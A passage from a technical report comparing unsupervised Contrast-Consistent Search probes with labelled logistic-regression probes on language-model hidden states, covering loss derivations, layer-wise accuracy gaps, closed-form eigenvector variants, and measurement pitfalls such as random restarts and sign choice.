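| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Either term alone can be minimized by a useless probe. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input makes the consistency term zero, and one that outputs 0 for every input makes the confidence term zero, even though it marks both answers to every question as false.

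Even with both loss terms, a probe that ignores its input can achieve a moderate loss. If it always outputs $p$, the loss is $(2p-1)^2+p^2=5p^2-4p+1$, which is lowest at $p=0.4$, where it equals 0.20. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a critical re-examination of CCS, uses this value as a baseline for trained probes.

We can also see what kind of direction the consistency term favours. Two sigmoid outputs sum to one exactly when their inputs are equal and opposite, so a pair is perfectly consistent if

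$$\theta\cdot(\tilde h^++\tilde h^-)=-2b .$$

The projection of the sum must therefore be the same for every pair. Both halves of a pair contain the same review, so along a direction that mainly tracks the review's topic, both projections rise or fall together, and their sum changes from one review to the next. A direction meets the requirement if one projection rises by as much as the other falls. A direction that tracks truth should do this, but the loss doesn't refer to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that a probe that follows any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach a loss of zero.

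Unlike logistic regression, CCS has a non-convex loss. A probe that gives 1 and 0 for a pair has the same loss as one that gives 0 and 1, while a probe halfway between them, with all its weights at zero, has a higher loss than either. Burns and colleagues therefore trained each probe from ten random starts, making 1,000 passes through the data each time, and kept the result with the lowest loss. Someone still has to decide which side means "positive", because swapping the two sides doesn't change the loss.

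### From two probabilities to one answer

To answer a question, CCS averages two estimates of the probability that the answer is "positive", one from each half:

$$\tilde p=\tfrac12\big(p^++(1-p^-)\big).$$

With 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the prediction is "positive". Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) show in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average is above 0.5 exactly when $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$, and because the sigmoid always increases, that happens exactly when

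$$\theta\cdot(\tilde h^+-\tilde h^-)>0 .$$

The bias affects which direction CCS finds during training, but it cancels out of the prediction, which depends only on the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair. The states of right and wrong answers therefore don't have to lie on opposite sides of a boundary. Fry and colleagues give an example from T5, an encoder-decoder model, in which the CCS boundary does not cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones.

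A prediction can be correct even when one of the probabilities is badly wrong. If the probe gives 0.99 to "positive" and 0.90 to "negative", the two probabilities contradict each other, and the loss is 1.60. The average of 0.99 and 1 − 0.90 is still 0.545, so the prediction is "positive". *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that CCS often produces contradictory probabilities like these on held-out pairs, but usually gives the right answer the higher probability. A probe can therefore predict well even if its held-out loss is above 0.20. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop interpreting the outputs as probabilities, which seems right because only their order affects the prediction.

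### The top principal component

Since CCS predicts from the differences $d_i=\tilde h_i^+-\tilde h_i^-$, we could look for a direction in those differences directly. Burns and colleagues also tried this simpler method. They took the top principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most,

$$w^*=\underset{\lVert w\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\;\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot d_i),$$

and predicted one answer if $w^*\cdot d_i$ was positive and the other if it was negative. The method has no probabilities, bias or random starts, because standard linear algebra gives the best direction exactly, up to its sign.

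It isn't obvious why the direction of greatest variance should have anything to do with right answers. In a blog post on a follow-up to CCS, EleutherAI, an AI research group, explains the connection with a familiar identity. If $A$ and $B$ are the projections of the two halves, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The two variances are large when the projections are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The covariance term increases the variance of the difference when the two halves move in opposite directions, which resembles consistency. Suppose $A$ is +1 for half the questions and −1 for the rest. If $B = -A$, the differences $A - B$ are +2 and −2 and their variance is 4, whereas if $B = A$, every difference is zero and so is the variance.

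Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, argues that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and not from the new loss, because the principal component of the pair differences is almost as accurate. He suggests that the remaining gap might exist because CCS has a bias and the principal component doesn't. Fry and colleagues derive that the bias cancels in the prediction, so it could help only by leading the training to a better direction.

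The two methods often choose quite different directions. Fry and colleagues approximated CCS with a loss that rewards widely spread differences between the two halves and penalises widely spread midpoints. The version that matched CCS most closely always put at least 90% of the weight on the midpoints, which the principal component ignores. Across four sets of hidden states and five datasets, the cosine similarity between the two methods' directions averaged 0.17, where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.02 for random directions and 0.78 for repeated runs of CCS.

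Variance also depends on scale. Burns and colleagues note that a network could stretch one direction of its hidden states and shrink it again in the next layer. This wouldn't change the network's behaviour, but it might make the stretched direction the top principal component. They therefore tested another variant, which looks for two tight, well-separated clusters of differences and isn't affected by such stretching.

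### Unequal inputs

Labels are not the only difference between the two probes in the original comparison. Burns and colleagues gave logistic regression both halves of the pair joined into one long vector, so it could learn separate weights for each half. CCS has to use the same weights for both. For a DeBERTa model with 1,536 numbers per state, the two probes compare as follows:

| | Logistic regression | CCS |
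|---|---|---|
| Labels in the loss | Yes | No |
| Input | Both halves joined | One half at a time |
| Weights, without the bias | 3,072 | 1,536 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Consistency plus confidence |
| Predicts "positive" if | $w_+\cdot\tilde h^++w_-\cdot\tilde h^-+b>0$ | $\theta\cdot\tilde h^+-\theta\cdot\tilde h^->0$ |

Both probes are linear, and both predict from a weighted sum of the same numbers. But the extra weights give logistic regression access to information that CCS cannot use. We can rewrite its weighted sum as

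$$w_+\cdot\tilde h^++w_-\cdot\tilde h^-=\frac{w_++w_-}{2}\cdot(\tilde h^++\tilde h^-)+\frac{w_+-w_-}{2}\cdot(\tilde h^+-\tilde h^-).$$

Logistic regression can use both the sum and the difference of the halves, whereas CCS predicts from the difference alone. Suppose the model represents the review's sentiment in the same way in both halves and never computes whether the proposed answer fits. Logistic regression can then predict the sentiment perfectly from the sum, but CCS can do no better than chance because the sentiment cancels out in the difference.

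At layer 0, the architecture would give logistic regression a higher starting accuracy than CCS even if both probes chose their directions perfectly. Suppose a researcher averages the token states in each half of a contrast pair, and the halves differ only in a single-token answer. Layer 0 states don't depend on context, so the difference between the two averages is the same for all reviews of the same length. CCS therefore has only the length to work with. Logistic regression on the joined averages can also use the words of the review, so it should do better than chance.

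Researchers can remove this inequality by changing the labelled probe. The code tutorial fits logistic regression to the difference between the halves, so it has as many weights as CCS. Fry and colleagues gave their labelled probe the same structure as CCS, with one set of weights for a single state.

Whether we train logistic regression on the joined states or on their differences affects what we can conclude when it succeeds and CCS fails. High held-out accuracy on the joined states shows that some direction in the joined space separates the classes, but that direction may rely on the sums of the paired states. If logistic regression succeeds on the differences with no bias, CCS could have made exactly the same predictions with the same weight vector. The information was then available to CCS in linear form, but its training found a different direction.

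### In what sense logistic regression is a ceiling

Burns and colleagues treat logistic regression as a ceiling because it uses labels, and they call it the ceiling of all possible methods in the caption to their layer curves. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) also call it an upper bound in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for comparing the two kinds of probe.

Logistic regression on the joined states can represent any CCS prediction rule by setting $w_+=\theta$, $w_-=-\theta$ and $b=0$. It can also represent many other rules, and it is trained on the correct labels. If it can't find a good direction, there is little reason to expect CCS to find one.

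Logistic regression estimates how well a linear probe can do with labels, but its score isn't a strict limit on held-out accuracy. It minimises cross-entropy on its training examples, and with thousands of weights it can overfit them, especially if it has too few examples or a poorly chosen penalty. On film reviews, using states from the decoder of UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, Fry and colleagues' CCS probe got 92.75% of 400 held-out examples right and their probe trained with labels got 92.00%, a difference of three examples. A non-linear probe could also score higher than logistic regression, since it could read information that no linear probe can, such as the product of two coordinates.

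## How far the two probes disagree at the same layer

Burns and colleagues ran both probes on the last layer of six models, and logistic regression beat CCS on all six. They used ten datasets: two each for sentiment, topics, natural language inference and story completion, and one each for questions about a passage and physical common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained the probes on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They worded each question in about nine ways and averaged the results.

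| Model | States | CCS (%) | Logistic regression (%) | Gap (points) | CCS's share of the margin over chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 62.1 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 41 |
| DeBERTa | Encoder | 78.5 | 86.1 | 7.6 | 79 |
| T5 | Encoder half | 71.5 | 84.6 | 13.1 | 62 |
| UnifiedQA | Encoder half | 82.1 | 89.8 | 7.7 | 81 |
| T0 | Decoder half | 77.6 | 90.5 | 12.9 | 68 |
| GPT-J | Decoder | 61.7 | 78.1 | 16.4 | 42 |
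| Mean without T0 | | 71.2 | 83.7 | 12.5 | 63 |

Burns and colleagues left T0, a relative of T5, out of the mean because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. For the three models with both an encoder and a decoder, they used whichever half generally gave CCS the lower loss. Four of the six comparisons therefore use encoder states.

The last column gives CCS's margin above chance as a share of logistic regression's, where chance is 50% because the data is balanced. On RoBERTa, logistic regression is 29.8 points above chance and CCS is 12.1 points above, or 41% as much. These shares slightly overstate CCS's performance, because Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labeling of its two sides gave the higher accuracy. A probe that guesses on 400 test questions would average about 52% under that rule.

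The gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of a score averaged over all ten datasets at no more than about 0.8 points, and the smallest gap is 7.6 points.

RoBERTa and DeBERTa differ by 6.3 points when probed with logistic regression and by 16.4 points when probed with CCS. Logistic regression, which is trained with labels, gets four in five answers right on RoBERTa, but a researcher who had only the CCS scores might conclude that RoBERTa barely represents the answers.

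### What the last-layer scores depend on

Both encoders had been fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Burns and colleagues chose these versions because they wanted to compare CCS with the models' own answers, which an encoder trained only on masked words can't easily give. They got each answer by comparing the model's probabilities for implication and contradiction. After an adjustment that made the two answers equally frequent, accuracy was 64.3% for RoBERTa and 76.3% for DeBERTa. CCS on RoBERTa was thus about two points less accurate than the model's own output.

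MNLI isn't among the ten test datasets, but it trains a model to recognise contradictions, which is close to recognising wrong answers. Fine-tuning also changes an encoder's top layers most, and the comparison used the last layer. The gap in the table may therefore differ from the gap in a RoBERTa or DeBERTa trained only to predict masked words.

Burns and colleagues tested a DeBERTa without the MNLI training on product reviews with the answer in the middle of the text. On 1,000 new Amazon reviews, CCS scored 93.7%, while answers computed from the model's output at the last token were right only 71.6% of the time. The CCS score was almost the same as the roughly 94% it reached on Amazon reviews with the fine-tuned DeBERTa and the usual prompts.

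So CCS doesn't need an encoder fine-tuned on inference, at least for sentiment. Burns and colleagues don't report a logistic-regression score for this setting, but it could be at most 6.3 points above the CCS score, since no probe can exceed 100%. The result is less informative about harder tasks. With the fine-tuned DeBERTa, CCS averaged 78.5% over all ten datasets, so if it scored 94% on Amazon reviews, it averaged only about 77% on the other nine. Fry and colleagues also used reviews, of films, when they found that CCS nearly tied with a labelled probe.

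The gap also appears without the CCS loss. On the same states, the top principal component of the pair differences averaged 70.1%, and the variant that looks for two tight clusters averaged 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. All three label-free methods were at least 12 points below logistic regression on average. They could still differ a lot on a single model. On T0, the principal component scored 65.3%, CCS 77.6% and the cluster method 79.0%. On RoBERTa, the principal component was the best of the three, at 65.7%.

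CCS can also score higher when it trains on questions from other datasets. Burns and colleagues trained one CCS probe per model on all ten datasets together. The average over the other five models hardly changed (71.5%), but T0's score rose from 77.6% to 84.8%, which reduced its gap from 12.9 points to 5.7. T0's last layer therefore contained a direction that CCS could use but usually missed when it trained on one dataset at a time. Training only on Amazon reviews and testing on the other datasets gave an average of 71.8%, slightly better than training on each dataset's own questions. Burns and colleagues suggest that right and wrong answers differ more clearly in a model's states when the task is easy.

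The text before a question can also change the gap between the two probes. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that each began with a series of absurd questions and answers, such as a claim that telescopes work by "eye beams". The table shows the effect on the two encoders and on the encoder half of UnifiedQA.

| Model | CCS without prefix (%) | CCS with prefix (%) | Logistic regression without prefix (%) | Logistic regression with prefix (%) |
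|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 62.2 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 75.4 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 | 90.1 |

On DeBERTa, the gap grew from 7.6 points to 10.9 while the labelled probe's score stayed almost constant, so the answers were as readable as before, but CCS found a worse direction. The principal component's score rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.4%. It is less clear why the prefix had this effect. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the cause may be the prompt's unusual format more than the false statements.

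### From one layer to a curve

A gap at the last layer doesn't determine the gap at any other layer. If $S_{\mathrm{LR}}(\ell)$ and $S_{\mathrm{CCS}}(\ell)$ are the two held-out scores at layer $\ell$, the gap there is

$$G(\ell)=S_{\mathrm{LR}}(\ell)-S_{\mathrm{CCS}}(\ell).$$

The curves coincide if $G(\ell)$ is close to zero at every layer. They are parallel if it is positive and roughly constant, in which case both probes peak at the same layer and the choice of probe affects only the height of the curve. If $G(\ell)$ changes with depth, the peaks can separate. Suppose logistic regression peaks at layer $m$. CCS will score higher at some other layer $k$ if

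$$G(m)-G(k)>S_{\mathrm{LR}}(m)-S_{\mathrm{LR}}(k),$$

that is, if the gap grows by more than logistic regression gains between the two layers.

This happens in the invented twelve-layer encoder from the start of the report. From layer 6 to layer 8, the labelled probe improves from 83% to 88%, a gain of 5 points. The gap grows by 8 points, from 17 to 25, so the unlabelled probe falls from 66% to 63% and peaks at layer 6. The size of the disagreement then depends on where we measure it:

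| Where we compare the probes (invented data) | Labelled (%) | Unlabelled (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 80 | 53 | 27 |
| Labelled probe's peak, layer 8 | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Unlabelled probe's peak, layer 6 | 83 | 66 | 17 |
| Each probe at its own peak | 88 | 66 | 22 |

The last row compares what each method can achieve when the researcher may choose the layer. Because the two probes no longer read the same vectors, this row can't be used to measure how much of a gap comes from how they read a single layer.

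Burns and colleagues plotted both probes' scores against depth for all six models. They probed every second layer, training separate probes on each dataset and averaging the scores. In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS did better on states from the middle of the network than on states from the end, so the last-layer score underestimates what CCS can do in these models. The gap between the probes is smaller in the middle than at the last layer only if logistic regression improves by less than CCS does, and Burns and colleagues discuss the curves only for CCS.

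They were also interested in the middle layers because these could show whether CCS merely recovered the model's output. If it did, it should work best just before the output, but the results for T5 and UnifiedQA are evidence against this. Without the absurd prefix, CCS was almost equally accurate on UnifiedQA's encoder (82.1%) and decoder (81.0%). With the prefix, its accuracy improved slightly on the encoder, as the table above shows, but fell to 73.5% on the decoder. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell by a similar amount, from 80.4% to 70.9%.

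Averaging curves over ten datasets can hide where a probe peaks on each one. If CCS peaked at layer 8 on half the datasets and at layer 16 on the rest, the average could look flat, or peak at a layer that is best for none of them. Reading only every second layer also leaves each peak uncertain by about one layer in either direction. A small offset between the two probes' peaks in such a plot would therefore be weak evidence that they peak at different layers.

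### CCS through the layers of sixteen models

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested whether CCS separates harmful statements from safe ones at every layer of sixteen models, including DeBERTa and BERT-base. A typical harmful statement is "Men should not show vulnerability", and its safe counterpart is "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". They followed each statement with "Yes" in one text and "No" in another, then trained CCS on these contrast pairs in the usual way. A safe statement counted as correctly classified if the averaged probability for "Yes" was above 0.5, and a harmful one if it was below.

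They call the method polarity-aware CCS because it also checks whether the probe treats the two statements as opposites. Let $p_s^+$ and $p_s^-$ be the probabilities for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $p_h^+$ and $p_h^-$ those for the harmful one. The contradiction index is

$$\mathrm{CI}=p_s^+\,p_h^++p_s^-\,p_h^-.$$

The first measure is 0 if the probe fully accepts one statement and fully rejects the other, and 1 if it fully accepts both. A probe that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.5. The second measure, polar consistency, compares how strongly the probe accepts one statement with how strongly it rejects the other. It is close to 0 for a perfectly consistent probe, but also for one that always outputs 0.5, so Sadiekh and colleagues warn against interpreting either measure without the probe's accuracy.

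They divided the models at two billion parameters and counted the layers at which CCS passed 62.5% and 75% accuracy on their two main datasets. These thresholds are a quarter and half of the way from chance (50%) to perfect accuracy.

| Models | Layers, counting layer 0 | At least 62.5% accurate | At least 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (encoders, decoders and paired BERTs) | 204 | 19% | 1.6% |
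| Large (decoders only) | 239 | 52.4% | 28% |

CCS failed at most layers of the small models. Sadiekh and colleagues probed the first token in encoders and the last token in decoders, so accuracy at layer 0 is bound to be at chance. But layer 0 makes up only about 6% of the small models' layers and 3% of the large models', so it explains few of the small models' failures.

The table confounds size with architecture, since all the large models are versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which are decoders. A comparison within the small group suggests that architecture isn't the main reason for the low scores. Over 102 encoder layers and 102 decoder layers per dataset, the median accuracies differed by only 0.9 points, though accuracy varied less across the encoder layers. BERT-base is on both sides of this comparison because Sadiekh and colleagues joined two copies of it into an encoder-decoder model.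 The combined model's results varied more across layers than those of any other type they tested.

Sadiekh and colleagues report that decoders separated the statements best in their middle layers, while encoders were more uniform across layers. The curve for a large DeBERTa fine-tuned to detect hate speech seems flatter than those of the decoders, and its peak was lower. One decoder, the instruction-tuned nine-billion-parameter Gemma, reached accuracies above 80%.

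As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In GPT-2 Large, the separation between harmful and safe statements collapsed, as we would expect if the probe had been using the negation. In the fine-tuned DeBERTa, the pattern stayed much the same. They attribute this to more robust representations in encoders. The probe may instead have relied on other words in the statements, which a model trained on hate speech might represent prominently whether or not the sentence negates them.

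Here too, correct predictions could come with contradictory probabilities. In the large models, layers with at least 75% accuracy had a median contradiction index of 0.41, not much below the 0.5 of a probe that never favors one answer over another.

Sadiekh and colleagues report $S_{\mathrm{CCS}}(\ell)$ but not $S_{\mathrm{LR}}(\ell)$, because they didn't train a probe with labels on the same states. At a layer where CCS scores 55%, logistic regression might score 60% or 95%. Burns and colleagues' 86.1% for DeBERTa can't replace the missing score, because it comes from different tasks, a different token and only the last layer. Neither study compares the labelled and unlabelled probes on BERT.

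### A smaller gap in decoders

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared logistic regression with a much simpler probe at the same layer in six decoders of about one to three billion parameters. The tests covered 17 concepts, such as sentiment, urgency and negation. For each concept, 250 pairs of sentences provided one text that expresses it and a similar text that doesn't. The simpler probe is difference-of-means, which uses the direction

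$$u=\frac{\bar h_+-\bar h_-}{\lVert \bar h_+-\bar h_-\rVert},$$

where $\bar h_+$ is the average state of the texts that express the concept and $\bar h_-$ the average of the others.

The probe Henry calls unsupervised doesn't require training a classifier, but it does use labels, because the researcher must know which text in each pair expresses the concept to compute the two averages. CCS uses no such labels, and its mean subtraction removes the corresponding difference between its two groups. Henry's comparison therefore shows how much two probes can differ when both use labels.

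The measure is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. Over 102 combinations of model and concept, logistic regression averaged 0.998 and difference-of-means 0.965. Linear discriminant analysis, another method that fits a direction to labels, averaged 0.997. The typical difference was smaller than the means suggest:

| Score of difference-of-means | Combinations | Average gain from logistic regression |
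|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 54 | 0.002 |
| Below 0.95 | 22 | 0.119 |
| All | 102 | 0.033 |

The 22 hardest combinations account for nearly four-fifths of the total gap. Most of them involve deception, threat severity, causation or authorisation. For the last three concepts, logistic regression did at least as well as it did on average, so the information was readable but the difference between the means did not capture it. An average gap of 3 points, or of 12 points in Burns and colleagues' table, may also reflect a few large failures among many near-ties.

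The simple direction recovers 93% of logistic regression's margin above chance. This is a more accurate comparison than Henry's figure of about 97%, which doesn't subtract chance. Many of the ties between the probes are at the maximum score. Logistic regression, with 400 training texts and at least 2,048 weights, scored exactly 1 on the held-out texts in 67% of combinations. Henry kept both sentences of each pair on the same side of the train-test split, so these perfect scores don't come from near-copies of training sentences. The concepts were too easy to show how far apart the probes might be on a harder task.

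A second comparison comes closer to a probe without labels. Delta-PCA takes the differences between paired states, $d_i=h_i^+-h_i^-$, and finds the leading eigenvector of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i\,d_i^{\top}.$$

Swapping the two texts in a pair changes $d_i$ to $-d_i$, which leaves $d_i d_i^{\top}$ the same. The method therefore requires paired texts, but it only requires labels for which text expresses the concept at the end, to decide which side of the direction represents the concept. In this respect it resembles the top principal component that Burns and colleagues tested.

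Henry tested the peak layer, where a concept's two classes were furthest apart relative to their spread, and what Henry calls the handoff layer, the first layer after the region around a peak (or the model's last layer, if the region extends that far). A geometric evolution map records how the difference-of-means direction changes from layer to layer within one of these regions. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the directions at the start and end of a region had an average cosine similarity of 0.285. Estimates from separate halves of the data typically had a cosine similarity of 0.97, but they were made at the peak layer, where estimates are most reliable. A direction fitted at one layer may therefore represent the same concept poorly several layers later, even if a new probe fitted there would score equally well.

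Removing a concept's direction at the handoff layers reduced the final separation between the classes more than removing it at the peaks in 341 of 493 combinations. This advantage seems to come from intervening later in the network. When Henry compared the handoff layers with an equal number of other layers at similar depths, the handoff layers reduced the separation more in only 263 combinations, or 53%, which is no better than chance. The comparison therefore doesn't support Henry's expectation that the handoff layer would be a better place to read a concept because the direction has stopped turning by then.

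Without labels, Delta-PCA scored nearly as high as the label-based difference-of-means at both layers. It was 0.0045 lower at the peak and 0.0071 lower at the handoff layer. Henry reports that it fell behind mainly where the two methods chose clearly different directions. How far it fell behind in those cases is uncertain, because the averages given for three groups of results imply an overall difference of about 0.028, several times larger than the difference at either layer.

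If the overall figures are right, the two curves nearly coincide at these two depths. The sentence pairs help explain why this gap is so much smaller than the one between CCS and logistic regression. The sentences in each pair differ by design in one concept, so that concept should dominate the differences between them. The two statements in a CCS contrast pair differ in more than whether the answer is right.

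## Disagreement produced by the measurement

CCS can score ten or twenty points below logistic regression for reasons unrelated to how the model represents the answers. Its training may have stopped at a poor solution, or the prompt may end at an unsuitable point. Other problems narrow the gap. The usual scoring rule favours CCS, and a labelled probe trained on too few examples scores lower than it would with more. Researchers can check for each of these problems before drawing conclusions about the model.

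### Thirty random starts

The CCS loss is non-convex, so the direction CCS finds can depend on its random initial weights. To measure this effect, Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS 30 times on each of nine datasets, using states from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a 32-layer decoder. They probed two tokens, the answer and the full stop after it. The table gives the lowest, median and highest accuracy (%) over the 30 runs, next to the accuracy of a closed-form method that has no random start.

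| Dataset | CCS, answer | Closed form, answer | CCS, full stop | Closed form, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 | 92 / 92 / 92 | 93 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 / 99 / 99 | 98 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 | 98 / 98 / 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 / 94 / 94 | 94 | 92 / 93 / 93 | 93 |
| Film reviews | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 | 87 / 88 / 89 | 89 |
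| EntailmentBank | 84 / 86 / 87 | 84 | 48 / 93 / 94 | 89 |
| SNLI | 49 / 86 / 90 | 82 | 81 / 85 / 93 | 87 |
| COPA | 51 / 55 / 68 | 53 | 47 / 47 / 52 | 48 |
| RTE | 46 / 50 / 61 | 50 | 45 / 57 / 68 | 58 |

The starting weights hardly affected the scores on the first five datasets. On SNLI, which tests inference between sentences, a single CCS training run on the answer token could score anywhere from 49% to 90% for the same states. In a separate set of 30 runs, EntailmentBank averaged 79% at the answer token, below its lowest score in the table. The results must therefore also depend on something besides the starting weights, perhaps how the questions were split into training and test sets.

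Burns and colleagues' ten restarts reduce this risk but don't remove it. If one start in five leads to a good solution, all ten fail to find one with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Keeping the run with the lowest loss helps only if lower loss goes with higher accuracy.

### Solving for the direction exactly

The closed-form method comes from an observation about the consistency term. Along a direction in which the states barely vary, every projection is close to zero and every probability close to 0.5, so the two probabilities in a pair sum to nearly one whatever the direction represents. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes with the consistency term alone, average accuracy fell from 99% to 70% on cities and from 87% to 60% on film reviews. With the confidence term alone, it was 98% and 81%. They conclude that a good direction needs high consistency relative to how much the states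 vary along it.

This condition leads to a standard problem in linear algebra. Let the rows of $X_+$ be the mean-subtracted states $\tilde h_i^+$, and the rows of $X_-$ the states $\tilde h_i^-$. For a unit vector $v$, consistency requires the projected sums $(X_++X_-)v$ to be small. Subtracting the variation of the individual states gives

$$\lVert (X_++X_-)v\rVert^2-\lVert X_+v\rVert^2-\lVert X_-v\rVert^2=v^\top M v,\qquad M=X_+^\top X_-+X_-^\top X_+ .$$

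The best direction makes $v^\top Mv$ as negative as possible. Because $M$ is symmetric, that direction is the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue, and standard software can compute this eigenvector exactly, up to sign. Starting from the differences $X_+-X_-$ instead gives $-v^\top Mv$, so the eigenvectors are the same but in reverse order.

Suppose there are two questions. Along one direction, the first question's pair projects to +1 and −1 and the second's to −1 and +1, so $v^\top Mv=-4$. Along another, the projections follow the same pattern at a tenth of the size, so the value is −0.04. The consistency term is zero for both directions, but the eigenvalue problem favours the first because its value is lower. A direction for the review's topic, with projections of +3 and +3 for one pair and −3 and −3 for the other, has a value of +36 and ranks last.

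The top principal component of the pair differences also has an exact solution, but it depends on variance as well as opposition between the halves. At the full stop in the cities data, it scored 51%, compared with 99% for the closed-form method. The second principal component scored 97%, so the information was in the next component. Among supervised probes, ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, also has an exact solution, and *Echoes of BERT* (2025) uses it to probe single layers. When both probes have exact solutions, neither score depends on a random starting point.

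The closed-form score helps diagnose a poor CCS result. On SNLI, the worst CCS run scored 49% while the closed-form method scored 82% on the same token's states, so a suitable direction existed and the optimiser failed to find it. If both methods score near chance, more restarts are unlikely to help much. The property may then not be linearly readable from the differences, or another property may satisfy the consistency condition better.

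COPA asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The closed-form direction scored 53% at the answer token, but the next eigenvector scored 70%, slightly above the best of the 30 CCS runs. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the strongest projections and found that the first direction separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the answer in which the guests went hungry had a high value, and the one in which they were gracious had a low value.

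Researchers can get some warning of this from the eigenvalues, without labels. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue stood out clearly. On COPA, the second stood out as well, and on SNLI the values were more evenly spread. CCS tended to be less reliable the less a single eigenvalue dominated. Researchers still need labels to confirm that the second direction is the right one, and a labelled probe on the same differences to show that the information is really absent. Schouten and Bloem don't report such a probe, so their results don't show whether layer 16 lacks the answers to RTE. The closed-form method doesn't minimise the CCS loss, which may be why it scored four points below the median CCS run at the full stop of EntailmentBank.

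### Choosing which side means "true"

The CCS loss doesn't determine which side of the probe's output means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two labellings. A probe that gets 30% right is therefore reported as 70% accurate. Logistic regression gets no such correction, so reporting CCS this way can only make the gap between the two methods look smaller.

If a probe guesses at random, choosing the better of its two labellings adds only about $40/\sqrt n$ points of accuracy on $n$ balanced test questions. Untrained probes can gain far more because their predictions are not independent random guesses. If right and wrong answers lie far apart, even an arbitrary direction often separates them to some extent, and it is equally likely to label them correctly or in reverse. For example, five random directions with accuracies of 25%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 75% average 50%, but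 they average 64% after the researcher picks the better labelling for each.

Fabien Roger, who found the contradictory probabilities when he re-examined CCS, measured this baseline on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He drew random unit vectors, as CCS does at the start of training, and scored them untrained. On some easy datasets, their accuracy averaged 75%. CCS and the labelled probes both did better than a lucky random direction could explain, so training did improve accuracy. But Roger included only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90%, so random probes probably do worse on harder ones.

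A random-probe baseline can change how large a gap seems. Suppose logistic regression scores 95%, CCS 85% and random directions 75%. CCS's margin above 50% is 78% of logistic regression's, but its margin above the random directions is only half as large as logistic regression's. Burns and colleagues didn't report scores for random probes, so we can't correct their results this way.

Some studies also take the maximum accuracy over layers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports the best CCS accuracy over both labellings and all layers: 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. The Alpaca figure is barely above chance, even with the best labelling and layer selected.

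A few labelled training examples are enough to fix the sign before testing. If a probe is right 80% of the time, a majority vote over eleven examples chooses the wrong labelling only about 1% of the time. Burns and colleagues also describe a method that in principle needs no labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. Provided the model understands "and", the side where the probe puts the joined statement is the false one. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) proposes training the probe beforehand in a way that breaks the symmetry, which reduces or removes the need for labels.

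### The last tokens of the prompt

A probe reads one token position, and the text there can affect CCS more than logistic regression. Roger tested this by adding text after the proposed answer. On the last layer of GPT-J, adding a full stop made no difference. Adding a confirmation ("That's right!") or a request for a judgement ("Mark for this question:") made CCS much less accurate, while logistic regression did as well as before. Since logistic regression could still recover the answers, the gap was due to the suffix rather than a loss of information.

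CCS performed better on prompts with distracting suffixes eight layers before the last layer than at the last layer. Without a suffix, it performed about equally well at both depths. Roger suggests that the last layer of a decoder mainly keeps information that helps predict the next token, but he doesn't know why logistic regression still works there. In UnifiedQA's encoder, the suffixes had no effect on CCS at either depth.

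This may be partly because the probe reads a different kind of token in an encoder. Burns and colleagues always took the last token, and standard encoder tokenisers normally end the input with the same closing symbol, whatever the suffix. In GPT-J, the last token is part of the answer or the suffix.

Many encoder studies read the first token instead. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) uses the classification token for BERT-style encoders and the last token for decoders, with the average over tokens as an alternative. In an encoder, the first token can attend to the answer anywhere in the input, so a suffix doesn't block access to the answer, but the information still has to reach the first token. At layer 0, the classification token's state is the same for every input, so both probes are at chance and their gap is zero by construction.

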